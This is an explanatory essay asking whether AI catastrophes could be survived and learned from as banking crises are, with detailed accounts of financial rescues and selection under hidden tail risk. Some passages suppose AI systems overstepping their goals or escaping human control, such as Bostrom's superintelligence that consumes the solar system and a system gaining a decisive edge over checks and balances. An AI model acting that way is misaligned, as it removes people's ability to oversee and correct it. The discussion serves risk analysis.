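# No lender of last resort for AI: whether AI catastrophes could be survived and learned from as financial crises are

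## What does it mean to say that AI has no lender of last resort?

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends in a panic when nobody else will. Alongside deposit insurance and other public support, it helps a modern financial system survive the failure of one or more banks. The claim that AI has no lender of last resort means that some AI failures would leave nobody outside the failure who could absorb the damage, repair it or start again. If that is right, societies could not learn from those failures as they hope to learn from banking crises.

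Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, is a recent example of a bank that was rescued after it failed. It had bought long-term bonds and mortgages while interest rates were low, and its balance sheet weakened when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates in 2022. Nearly 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 per account that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees, so clients who heard of the trouble had good reason to withdraw their money. The FDIC took over the bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Sunday evening regulators had guaranteed every deposit, and two weeks later another bank bought the business at a discount while the FDIC absorbed an estimated $20 billion of losses. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the source of this account, condemns the guarantee as a gift to rich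 depositors of a bank too small to threaten the financial system. Whether or not regulators should have stepped in, they were clearly able to.

The contrasting case, in which no one can step in as a rescuer, is only a thought experiment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes people building a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, and mistakenly giving it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. No one is left to arrange a rescue, as officials can in a financial crisis. Bostrom roughly ranked this fourth among sudden ways for intelligent life to end, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation that we might be living in, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for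 discussion. The thought experiment illustrates such a failure but isn't evidence that one is likely.

### The basic terms

A backstop is any arrangement that stops a failure from spreading or absorbs losses that others cannot bear. A lender of last resort is one kind of backstop, but in the argument about AI the phrase loosely means any backstop. Silicon Valley Bank's main rescuer, for example, was a deposit insurer, which is another kind.

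The help a failing firm needs depends on whether it is illiquid or insolvent. An illiquid firm has enough assets to cover its debts but cannot pay what is due now, so a loan may save it. An insolvent firm owes more than its assets are worth, so somebody has to take a loss. When the investment bank Bear Stearns ran short of cash in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York first tried a bridge loan. The loan failed to steady the firm, and the authorities arranged a sale to JPMorgan Chase in which the New York Fed bore nearly all the risk on some $30 billion. Governments also use resolution, a legal procedure that winds up or restructures a failing bank while keeping its essential services running, and recapitalization, which replaces lost capital with private or public money.

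Backstops are known to create moral hazard, which means that people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The economists Cochrane and Seru compare this to a town that builds a great firehouse, where people then start storing gasoline in their basements and neglecting their extinguishers.

A blowup is a sudden loss large enough to destroy a firm or fund. It often comes from hidden tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss that does not show in the record until it happens. Suppose a fund beats its careful rivals every year it survives but has a 1% chance each year of wiping itself out. Its chance of surviving ten years is about 90% (0.99^10), so most such funds will look like the better investment for a decade. Something similar happened with mortgage risk before 2008. The Open Markets Institute points out that most of the models financial firms relied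 on went back only a few years, much less than the life of a typical fixed-rate mortgage and too short a time to include a serious crisis.

Ruin is a loss that ends all further play, as when a gambler's bankroll reaches zero. An unrecoverable failure is one after which the affected system cannot return to its earlier condition or try again. Whether a failure is unrecoverable depends on which system is being considered. Bear Stearns's collapse was unrecoverable for the firm but not for American banking. The learning loop consists of four steps, all of them necessary, in which people survive a failure, detect it, explain it and then make a change that makes a repeat less likely.

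### The argument in steps

1. Competition can favour strategies with hidden tail risk, because their gains show early and their dangers do not.
2. In finance, the system survives the resulting blowups because a backstop exists.
3. The survivors then learn, and change how they lend, invest or regulate.
4. Some AI failures could destroy the backstop, or the survivors themselves.
5. For those failures, the learning loop cannot correct the selection of risky strategies.

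The claim about competition is meant to apply to both finance and AI. The claims about survival and learning concern finance, and can be checked against a long record. No event has yet tested the claim that an AI failure could destroy the backstop. The conclusion is an inference from these premises. It covers only failures that nobody can recover from, so it is compatible with the view that most AI failures are recoverable. People dispute all of the premises to some degree.

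*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models competition as a game in which several players develop a risky technology and then use it against one another. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own version. Tighter restrictions lower the chance of a catastrophe but also make the technology less powerful in the contest. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restriction, even when they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. They still have a reason to be reckless even if they all value winning far less than they fear being wiped out. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives evidence from real industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about and downplayed flaws in the flight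 control system of the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants. These cases support the idea that cutting corners can benefit a company, but the learning loop still worked in both, because outsiders survived, found the fault and held the company accountable.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition in AI has mostly pushed the other way. He says the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make a system behave as people intend. This is plausible for behaviour that customers see every day, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. It is less reassuring about a fault that appears once in millions of uses, or only in conditions that no customer has created, because such a fault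 costs its maker no sales until it does damage. Rinehart could therefore be right about alignment in general even if hidden tail risk has not fallen.

The claim that finance survives through its backstops has good support. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026) argue that the impact of a crisis depends more on the response than on the initial disturbance. They note that the 2008 crisis did great damage but did not set off a cycle of retaliation like the one between the world wars. But financial backstops are finite, so finance has a milder version of AI's lack of a rescuer. Cochrane and Seru think the worst outcome is that everybody expects a bailout and the government cannot provide one. They read recent inflation as a sign that the US government is near the limit of what it can borrow and print for bailouts.

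Whether the survivors learn is even more contested. People lived through the 2008 financial crisis and could study it, yet they disagree about whether the reforms that followed worked. Cochrane and Seru think the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform, failed to keep its promise to regulate away risk and bailouts. The Open Markets Institute blames industry influence for weakening the law before it passed and its enforcement afterwards. Others point to a sharp fall in US bank failures since the reforms.

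### What would make an AI failure different?

The claim about AI rests mainly on Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal risks. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, and Bostrom counts even major global recessions as endurable. A terminal disaster destroys its victims or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole.

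Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that would be terminal in this sense: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They argue that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these. Populations are dispersed, their circumstances differ, and some may adapt, so anyone who calls a failure final must also explain why intervention and recovery would not work. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI risk, offers one possible explanation. A system with a decisive cognitive and strategic edge could make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant, leaving the rest of humanity unable to contest its choices. This explanation depends mostly on whether a system could gain such an edge before anyone could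 respond.

Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, reach a related conclusion from the finance side. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, ask whether AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, could be made safe by something like bank capital. Capital works because a unit of it offsets a unit of loss. In the standard notation,

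ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m,

where ρ measures the risk of a position X and m is the cash added to it. The rule presupposes that losses share a unit, that the buffer can absorb a loss wherever it arises, and that later money can make the loss good. Harm by AI agents, they argue, can violate all of this. No agreed exchange rate turns a leaked customer record into dollars. Human review capacity cannot stand in for the ability to roll an action back. And no reserve retrieves a stolen dataset or reverses an irrevocable payment. For irreversible harm they conclude that only prevention works: on the assumption that reviewers cannot intercept the action before it takes effect, no amount of spending on detection or repair will keep the risk within a set limit.

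But their examples also show a gap in the argument. When a company loses a dataset for good, managers, regulators and competitors can still find out why, so they can learn from the failure even though the harm is irreversible. An irreversible failure prevents learning only if it also removes the people or institutions that would do the learning.

If an AI catastrophe were unrecoverable, people could not use its lessons to prevent another. Bostrom wrote that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is an unworkable approach to existential risks. Competition would not weed out the reckless strategy either, as it does when one fund collapses and cautious funds stay in business, because the catastrophe would also destroy the cautious. Whether people could learn enough beforehand, from failures they do survive, remains an open question. Bostrom conceded that small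 meteor impacts help us estimate the odds of a large one, but added that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. For AI, the answer depends on how well lessons from weaker or safer systems transfer to stronger ones. If they transfer poorly, the first use of a sufficiently dangerous system would be a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

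### Two meanings of "AI bailout"

Much of the public talk about AI bailouts concerns money. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then walked the comment back after public outrage. The Open Markets Institute expects more such requests if the AI investment boom collapses and argues for refusing them. It reasons that technology companies, unlike banks, do not hold the money people use to pay their bills and can go through ordinary bankruptcy. *No More Bailouts*, a proposal from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, would bar the Federal Reserve from using lender-of-last-resort funds for failing AI firms.

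The argument above is about repairing harm that AI systems do, which is a separate problem from rescuing AI companies that run out of money. An AI company may go bankrupt without its systems having hurt anyone. A lender of last resort is available in that case, and the question is whether to use it. But a company with ample cash may release a system that does damage no sum of money can repair, even if a central bank lends without limit.

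*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers what happens if the AI industry becomes so important to the economy that governments cannot credibly promise to let it fail after a disaster. Companies might then prepare less because they expect public aid, a problem the article calls charity hazard. The hazard arises only if the disaster is big enough to force an emergency response. Even then, an AI counterpart to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island might provoke a backlash that brings harsh regulation instead of a rescue. A rescue is less of a concern the more likely such a backlash is.

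### Do the defences built after 2008 offer a roadmap?

Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, start from nearly the opposite view. They maintain that the defences built after 2008 offer a roadmap for the systemic risks now accumulating in the AI industry, and they call the potential financial risk manageable. Mendonca is a former McKinsey partner, and Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. The rule they admire most requires banks whose failure would be catastrophic to hold enough equity and long-term debt to absorb their own losses.

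Mendonca and Baily are concerned about concentration and breakdown. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control roughly 88% of the business market for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. An outage, an earthquake or a regulatory shock could therefore hit many users at once. Mendonca and Baily grant that no post-2008 tool translates directly to AI, and propose three adaptations. First, regulators would identify which AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers have become critical to finance. Second, those providers would have to demonstrate spare capacity and genuine substitutes instead of holding a capital buffer, and financial firms would face limits on their reliance on any one supplier. Third, regulators would run stress tests for failures that hit many firms at once.

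Mendonca and Baily's roadmap does not address an AI system that escapes human control. In every scenario they list, the engineers, the regulators and the central bank are still there afterward. Their optimism is therefore compatible with Bostrom's pessimism, and the roadmap does not answer the argument about unrecoverable failure. Mendonca and Baily think the displacement of workers is a far more consequential problem than the financial one.

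The roadmap has critics even within its own field. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, find in a game-theoretic model that AI makes crises faster and more severe, which would leave less time to organize a rescue. Judge (2026) sees even odds that the debt behind the AI boom leads to either financial instability or an employment shock, and argues that bailing out both Wall Street and the AI industry would likely destroy what is left of the Federal Reserve's independence. Nagaraj and Lee observe that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so a bank with three AI suppliers may have no real substitute if all three run on that model.

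## How does a financial system survive the failure of its banks?

Banks borrow from people who can ask for their money back at any moment, and lend it out for years. Even a careful bank keeps only a little of its deposits in cash and relies on most customers not withdrawing their money. When too many withdraw, or the bank's loans go bad, the authorities can lend to it, make its shareholders and creditors absorb the losses while it stays open, or find somebody to put in new capital. Most rescues combine these tools, but each has its own limit.

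### Emergency lending

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 10 in cash and 90 in loans to customers. It owes 80 to depositors and 14 to investors who hold its long-term debt. The remaining 6 is equity, which belongs to shareholders, so the bank is solvent. Then a false rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw 50. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and has to raise another 40 by selling loans, but buyers know it must sell quickly and offer only 70 cents on the dollar. To raise 40, it must sell loans worth about 57, at a loss of about 17, which is nearly three times its equity. The run leaves the bank insolvent, with assets of about 33 and debts of 44.

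Every depositor in this story acted sensibly. A depositor is better off waiting and collecting interest if the others wait, but better off running first if the others run. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of this in 1983. It has two equilibria, one in which depositors wait and one in which they run. A believable promise of emergency lending removes the run equilibrium, and in the model the lender may never have to lend, because depositors no longer fear that the bank will run out of cash.

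If the run has already begun, the central bank lends the missing 40 and takes, say, 50 of the bank's loans as collateral, so the bank doesn't have to sell anything. The bank still has loans of 90, and it now owes 30 to depositors, 40 to the central bank and 14 to its bondholders, so its equity is still 6, less the interest. Danielsson (2026) explains in *Bailouts*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, that a central bank can lend on this scale because it creates the balances that banks are short of. It can do this only in its own currency.

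The classic rule for such lending grew out of the failure of Overend, Gurney, the largest discount house in London. The firm was a wholesale dealer in short-term commercial debt, but it had also made long, illiquid loans linked to shipping and railways, the new technologies of the day. In 1865 it sold shares to the public while concealing large bad debts. It asked the Bank of England for help in 1866, the Bank refused, and panic spread. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out what a central bank should do in a panic. His advice is usually summarized as lending freely, at a penalty rate of interest, against good security. Lending freely stops the panic. The penalty rate keeps away banks that could borrow elsewhere and encourages the others to repay quickly, and the security protects the lender. The economic historian Michael Bordo dates Britain's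 last panic to 1866 and credits the Bank of England with preventing others in 1878, 1890 and 1914.

Bagehot's rule is hard to follow in practice. A central bank that lends only against good collateral has to judge which collateral is good, and in a panic investors shun assets they thought safe a month earlier. Danielsson says it can be impossible to tell in real time whether a bank is illiquid or insolvent, so the authorities often err on the side of helping. Banks also put off asking for help, because borrowing from the central bank signals that nobody else will lend to them. During the Great Depression, a US government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, deterred banks from applying by publishing a list of its borrowers.

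### Resolution

A loan can't make an insolvent bank solvent, because it adds as much debt as cash. Ordinary bankruptcy would share out the losses, but too slowly for customers who need their money to pay wages, so the authorities use a process called resolution. In a bail-in, the form of resolution that regulators designed after 2008, the authority cancels the bank's shares, then writes down certain debts or converts them into new shares.

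Suppose that the same bank's 14 of long-term debt is convertible, and that the bank loses 12 on bad loans. The loss wipes out the equity of 6 and then 6 of the debt. The authority converts the remaining 8 of debt into shares, so the former bondholders now own the bank. It has assets of 88, deposits of 80 and equity of 8, which makes it better capitalized than before the loss. Neither depositors nor taxpayers have lost any money.

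| | Before | Loss of 12, after conversion | Loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 70 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Convertible debt | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Equity | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A loss of 30 is more than equity and convertible debt can absorb, since together they come to 20. The loss leaves the bank with assets of 70 against deposits of 80, and depositors, a deposit insurer or the state has to bear the remaining 10.

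A bail-in also brings in no cash. It changes who owns the bank and what it owes, but depositors may keep withdrawing their money even though the bank is now solvent. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2024), therefore wants bail-in combined with a public liquidity backstop, meaning central bank loans that the state guarantees. Resolution worked well for a single bank in Spain in 2017, when the authorities wrote down the shares and capital instruments of Banco Popular and sold it to Santander for €1, at no cost to the Spanish taxpayer. Danielsson doubts that the method would work when many banks fail together, because imposing losses on one bank's creditors may frighten the creditors of the next.

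### New capital

Recapitalization covers the losses that exceed a bank's buffers and rebuilds its equity. After the loss of 30, the example bank needs 10 to repay its depositors in full and 8 to restore its original equity, so a rescuer would have to put in 18. A private buyer may do this if the business is worth having. Otherwise the state has to step in, by buying ordinary shares, buying preference shares that pay a fixed return, lending, or guaranteeing the bank's debts. Danielsson notes that taxpayers should generally prefer these options in that order and that banks prefer the reverse. Shares let taxpayers profit if the bank recovers, while a guarantee leaves taxpayers with a cost that is hard to price.

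Sweden and Ireland show how much a bank rescue depends on the state's own finances. In 1992 Sweden moved its banks' bad assets into separate companies and sold the healthy parts. The rescue initially cost about 4% of a year's output, and later sales recovered roughly half of that. Shareholders took losses, and nobody had reason to doubt that the Swedish state could pay. In 2008 Ireland, whose banking system was among the largest in Europe relative to its economy, guaranteed most of the debts of its largest banks. The guarantee and the recapitalizations that followed moved the banks' losses onto the state, and by the end of 2010 Ireland had to borrow from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Danielsson's cardinal rule for a bailout is that even the worst case must not threaten the state's solvency.

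### Four rescues

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment firm for wealthy clients, whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and had borrowed more than $120 billion. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar bonds would move together. After Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest assets, the prices moved apart, and within weeks the fund had lost most of its capital. Its lenders feared that if it collapsed they would all be selling the same assets at once. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the heads of the big Wall Street firms, and on September 23 fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Fed hosted the meeting but put in no money. The new owners wound the fund down gradually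 and got their money back.

One of the fourteen was Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt ten years later. In 2008 the firms that might have rescued others were in trouble themselves, so the rescue had to come from the state. Congress authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, of which the Treasury paid out $443 billion, partly by buying shares in banks. By Danielsson's figures the net cost was about $31 billion when the program closed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending was larger, with more than $1 trillion outstanding at its peak. It kept the borrowers' names secret until the courts and Congress forced it to release them. Most of the money came back, but Danielsson warns against reading too much into that, because the final cost doesn't show whether the banks were solvent at the worst moment or how much risk the public was carrying at the time.

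Silicon Valley Bank failed much faster. It had recorded most of its bonds at the price it paid for them, so the losses from rising interest rates appeared only in the footnotes to its accounts. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities at a loss and would raise capital. Depositors, many of whom knew one another and were talking online, withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the morning of March 10. The bank had not pledged nearly enough collateral to the Federal Reserve to borrow that much in time. The FDIC let the shareholders and the holding company's bondholders lose everything, and it charged other banks a special levy to cover the cost of guaranteeing US deposits. FDIC insurance did not cover deposits at the Cayman Islands branch, so those depositors were treated as ordinary creditors.

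Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, also suffered a run, slow at first and then sudden. Clients withdrew CHF 184 billion between the start of 2022 and the end of March 2023. On March 15 the Swiss authorities said the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, and four days later they announced its sale to UBS, a rival, for CHF 3 billion. The state promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses, and the Swiss National Bank offered up to CHF 200 billion of liquidity, half of it with a federal guarantee. Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion by the end of March and later repaid all of it, according to AWP/SDA's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). UBS ended the guarantees within the year, at no loss to the state.

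The authorities used emergency law instead of the resolution procedure they had prepared for exactly this kind of bank. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16.5 billion of AT1 bonds, which a bank may cancel if it gets into serious trouble. Shareholders normally lose their money before bondholders do, but they still received the CHF 3 billion. Some 3,000 investors sued, and they won the first ruling in October 2025, as the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) reports. The judges found that the event that would have allowed the write-off had never occurred, because the bank had enough capital at the time and the state's help only kept it liquid. They also found that the government had added the relevant clause to its emergency ordinance on the day of the rescue, and that the clause was unconstitutional.

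The Federal Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the investors get their bonds back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the court, and UBS has appealed too. Until the court rules, the bonds remain worthless, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The state has already won a separate case, in which the Supreme Court upheld an order that cancelled or cut bonuses for senior Credit Suisse staff. That ruling is expected to affect as many as 1,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

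### What the rescues had in common

Each failure had a rescuer outside it whose own finances were intact. In 1998 it was a group of private firms, in 2008 the US government and its central bank, and in 2023 the FDIC, the Swiss state and UBS. The rescuer's health can matter more than the size of the loss. In notes on AI and finance, Danielsson (2026) observes that a shock manageable on a calm day can become systemic during a liquidity crisis, when it also impairs the institutions meant to contain it.

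The losses were also claims, which a law or a contract can move from one party to another. In the clearest example, FINMA moved CHF 16.5 billion of losses onto Credit Suisse bondholders on a Sunday, and more than three years later judges may still move them to someone else. UBS has been running the bank while the bondholders fight over who pays.

The failures did not physically harm people or equipment. Silicon Valley Bank had the same staff, computers and customer records on the Monday after its collapse as on the Friday before. When a mortgage goes bad, the lender loses some of its claim on a house, but somebody can still live in the house. A rescuer therefore only has to repair the balance sheet.

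Rescuers also had enough time, though sometimes barely. The Wall Street firms had a few days to save Long-Term Capital Management. The US and Swiss authorities relied on weekends, when markets are closed and a run can pause. Bank failures in 2008 came in waves over months, which gave Congress time to reject the $700 billion program and then pass it.

Four successful rescues can't prove that all of these conditions are necessary. A better test is a country where one of them was missing.

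### Iceland, where the banks outgrew the state

By 2008 Iceland's three large banks, Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing, had assets of nearly ten times the country's annual output. Much of what they owed was in euros, pounds and dollars. The Central Bank of Iceland could create unlimited krónur but had only modest reserves of foreign money. That autumn the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but not to Iceland's. No Icelandic institution could save the three banks, and they all failed within three days in early October.

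Iceland let most of each bank fail and saved the part it needed. An emergency law put depositors ahead of bondholders, and the government moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks that it could afford to capitalize. The old banks kept the foreign debts, and their mostly foreign creditors took enormous losses. Cards and payments inside the country kept working. Britain and the Netherlands compensated savers with Landsbanki's online accounts, then tried for years to recover the cost from Iceland, until a European court found in 2013 that the Icelandic state had not broken its deposit insurance obligations.

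In November the IMF approved a loan of $2.1 billion. The Nordic countries pledged another $2.5 billion, and Poland and the Faroe Islands lent smaller amounts. The government also restricted the movement of money out of the country, and did not fully lift these capital controls until 2017. The króna lost about half its value against the euro, and output fell by roughly a tenth over two years. But the fishing fleet, aluminium smelters and power stations were still there, and the cheap currency helped exports and tourism.

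Iceland shows that a financial system can survive the failure of its banks, and that the rescuer can come from outside the country. Iceland still needed a lender that the crisis had not crippled. Claims could move to foreign creditors, the real economy was intact, and capital controls gave the country time that the banks had not had. If every country that might have lent to Iceland had been in the same position, it would have had no one to borrow from.

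### What a rescue does not bring back

A banking system can survive a crisis and still leave the country permanently poorer than it would have been. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008) tracked a large group of countries after various shocks and found that a banking crisis lowered output by about 7.5% relative to its earlier path. Growth resumed, but ten years later the countries had regained almost none of the lost output. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014) examined 100 banking crises and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its pre-crisis level.

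Comparing a country's output after a crisis with its earlier growth path may overstate the loss. Crises tend to follow booms, and a country that was growing unsustainably fast would have slowed down even without a bank failure. Christina and David Romer also found smaller and much more varied losses in rich countries after 1967. In *Why Some Times Are Different* (2018), they link the variation to the state's ability to respond. Output fell by less than 1% where the government had low debt and the central bank had room to cut interest rates, and by almost 10% where neither was true. That fits the cases of Sweden and Ireland, though countries with sound finances may differ in other ways that also help.

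Recovery in finance therefore means that the system works again and people can try something else, though they seldom get back what they lost. A worker who spent three years unemployed after 2008 does not get those years back when the Treasury sells its bank shares at a profit. Contrasts between finance and AI sometimes wrongly assume that financial damage can always be undone.

### How much time would a faster crisis leave?

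Of the conditions for a rescue, AI in finance most directly threatens time. Danielsson and Uthemann model a market in which each investor responds to a shock by either running (selling or withdrawing funds) or staying. Staying costs an amount c and pays b if no crisis happens. Running costs and pays nothing. The strength of the system is a number between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.3, a crisis breaks out once 30% of investors have run.

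An investor undecided between staying and running can't predict what the others will do, and treats every possible share of investors running as equally likely. If the system has strength s, the chance of avoiding a crisis is then also s, and staying is worth bs − c on average. This is zero when s = c/b, so investors run whenever the system's strength is below c/b.

Speed enters through the chance of getting out in time. Humans who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI traders always succeed. If AI traders make up a share μ of the market, the strength below which a crisis occurs becomes

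T = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose that c is half of b and that humans get out 60% of the time. The threshold is then 0.30 with no AI traders, 0.40 when half the traders are AI, and 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a strength of 0.35 is safe with no AI traders but suffers a run in the other two cases, even though its banks are the same. When fast traders leave, they also do more damage to those who remain, which gives everyone a stronger reason to leave early.

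AI traders are also likely to read the situation more accurately. In the model, this leaves the threshold where it is but makes behaviour change sharply there, from almost nobody running when the system is just above it to almost everybody running when it is just below. If the traders also rely on similar data, they may coordinate on a run without communicating. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. Tail risk in such a market would be hidden, because the market would look unusually calm until it broke.

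They predict that a crisis that once took days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours. This is plausible, and the withdrawal of $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day is some evidence for it, but it doesn't follow from their equations, which don't specify how long a crisis takes. The model does show that fast traders make a run possible in a system that would have survived with slower ones.

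Danielsson and Uthemann propose settling the terms of emergency lending before anyone needs it. Central banks would commit to facilities that start automatically when market indicators cross set levels. To protect public money and limit moral hazard, the rules would fix in advance what collateral the central bank accepts and how much it discounts that collateral from market value. Large non-bank firms might also need access. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect the promise of lending to prevent some runs, as Diamond and Dybvig argued a promise could, because an AI trader has less reason to withdraw if it predicts that the central bank will lend.

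Danielsson explains in his own lecture notes that bail-ins have no automatic triggers because banks would manipulate their accounts to avoid reaching a trigger, and investors would bet on when it would be reached. Automatic lending invites similar manipulation and speculation. And if experienced officials can't tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one over a weekend, a formula that acts in minutes will sometimes lend to an insolvent bank. Strict collateral rules limit the central bank's losses from such mistakes, but also reduce the number of banks it can save.

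Lending is easier to automate than deciding who takes the losses, which involves property rights. The Swiss judgment shows what can happen when a government writes the rules on the day it needs them. Switzerland is now trying to write them in advance. AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026) reports that the government has proposed changes to the law, and that FINMA wants secure legal grounds for options such as ordering the sale of an entire bank. FINMA believes a bail-in could now recapitalize UBS in a crisis, but only if the state also stands ready to provide extensive liquidity.

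## Do markets learn from blowups?

A rescue keeps the financial system running, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone behaves better afterwards. Markets can learn through selection, as bad strategies lose capital. Surviving firms can copy what worked and avoid what failed, and governments can write new rules. Each of these works some of the time, but hidden tail risk interferes with all three.

### Selection by profit and loss

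Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms cannot maximize profits under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody can foresee which will occur. But firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only people still moving are those who happened to pick that road, and they look wise although they were just lucky.

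Alchian cautioned that a firm may survive by luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second, eight hours a day, until the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. An old firm may be like one of those pairs, so its age is little evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out and how large their risks were. Alchian also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful.

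Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend standard economics in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximized returns, because a firm that does otherwise tends to lose resources and can then stay in business only with outside money. This exception matters here because a bailout is outside money. Friedman applied the same reasoning to speculators, arguing that those who destabilize prices lose money because they must on average buy high and sell low.

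Later economists worked out when markets favour better-informed investors. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) showed that, among investors who save the same share of their wealth, the market favours those whose wealth has the highest expected logarithmic growth. This measure penalises large losses heavily and treats ruin as infinitely bad. But an investor with accurate beliefs may bet too timidly and lose ground to a rival whose beliefs are wrong. Their *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) found that investors with accurate beliefs win in the long run if all investors are equally patient, the economy's total wealth stays bounded and people can trade every risk. If some risks cannot be traded, investors with accurate beliefs may lose.

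Investors with wrong beliefs can also keep moving prices after they have lost nearly all their wealth, because they still bet heavily on unlikely events, as Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006). All these results concern the long run. A fund with a 5% yearly chance of ruin will eventually fail, but that may happen after its manager has retired.

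### How hidden tail risk passes the test

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and used real market prices to calculate how it would have done from 1992 to 1999. It would have returned about 2,721%, compared with 367% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It would have lost money in 6 of 96 months, while the index fell in 36. The strategy took no skill. Each month the fund in effect sold crash insurance by selling put options, which pay the buyer if the market falls below a set level, in this case about 7% below the current price.

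The fund survived the crisis that ruined Long-Term Capital Management. It lost 18% in August 1998 and 16% in September, and still finished the year up 87%. But as the economics blog Econbrowser points out, a fund that uses this strategy for long enough will eventually meet a fall big enough to wipe it out.

A fund's own record says very little about such a risk. Lo calculates how many years of data would be needed to estimate a 5% yearly chance of disaster with a standard error of one percentage point:

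0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years.

Observers can learn much more about a risk if many funds take it separately. Suppose 1,000 funds each earn 10% a year but have an independent 5% chance each year of losing everything, while a safe fund earns 8%. The risky strategy is worse, because its expected growth is only 4.5% a year (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). But the funds that survive look better than the safe one, because they have earned 10% a year.

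| Years | Risky funds still ahead | $100 in a surviving risky fund | $100 in the safe fund | $100 spread over all the risky funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $110 | $108 | $104.50 |
| 5 | 77% | $161 | $147 | $125 |
| 10 | 60% | $259 | $216 | $155 |
| 20 | 36% | $673 | $466 | $241 |

An observer who can see all 1,000 funds will spot the problem within a year, even though 95% of the managers using the risky strategy will have beaten the safe fund. The risky strategy would break even with the safe one if the yearly chance of ruin were 1.8%, which would mean about 18 failures in the first year. Instead roughly 50 funds fail, give or take 7, which is enough to show that the strategy is worse. An investor who looks at a single fund with ten good years behind it learns much less, because about 60% of the risky funds would have such a record, and so would 83% of funds with the break-even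 risk.

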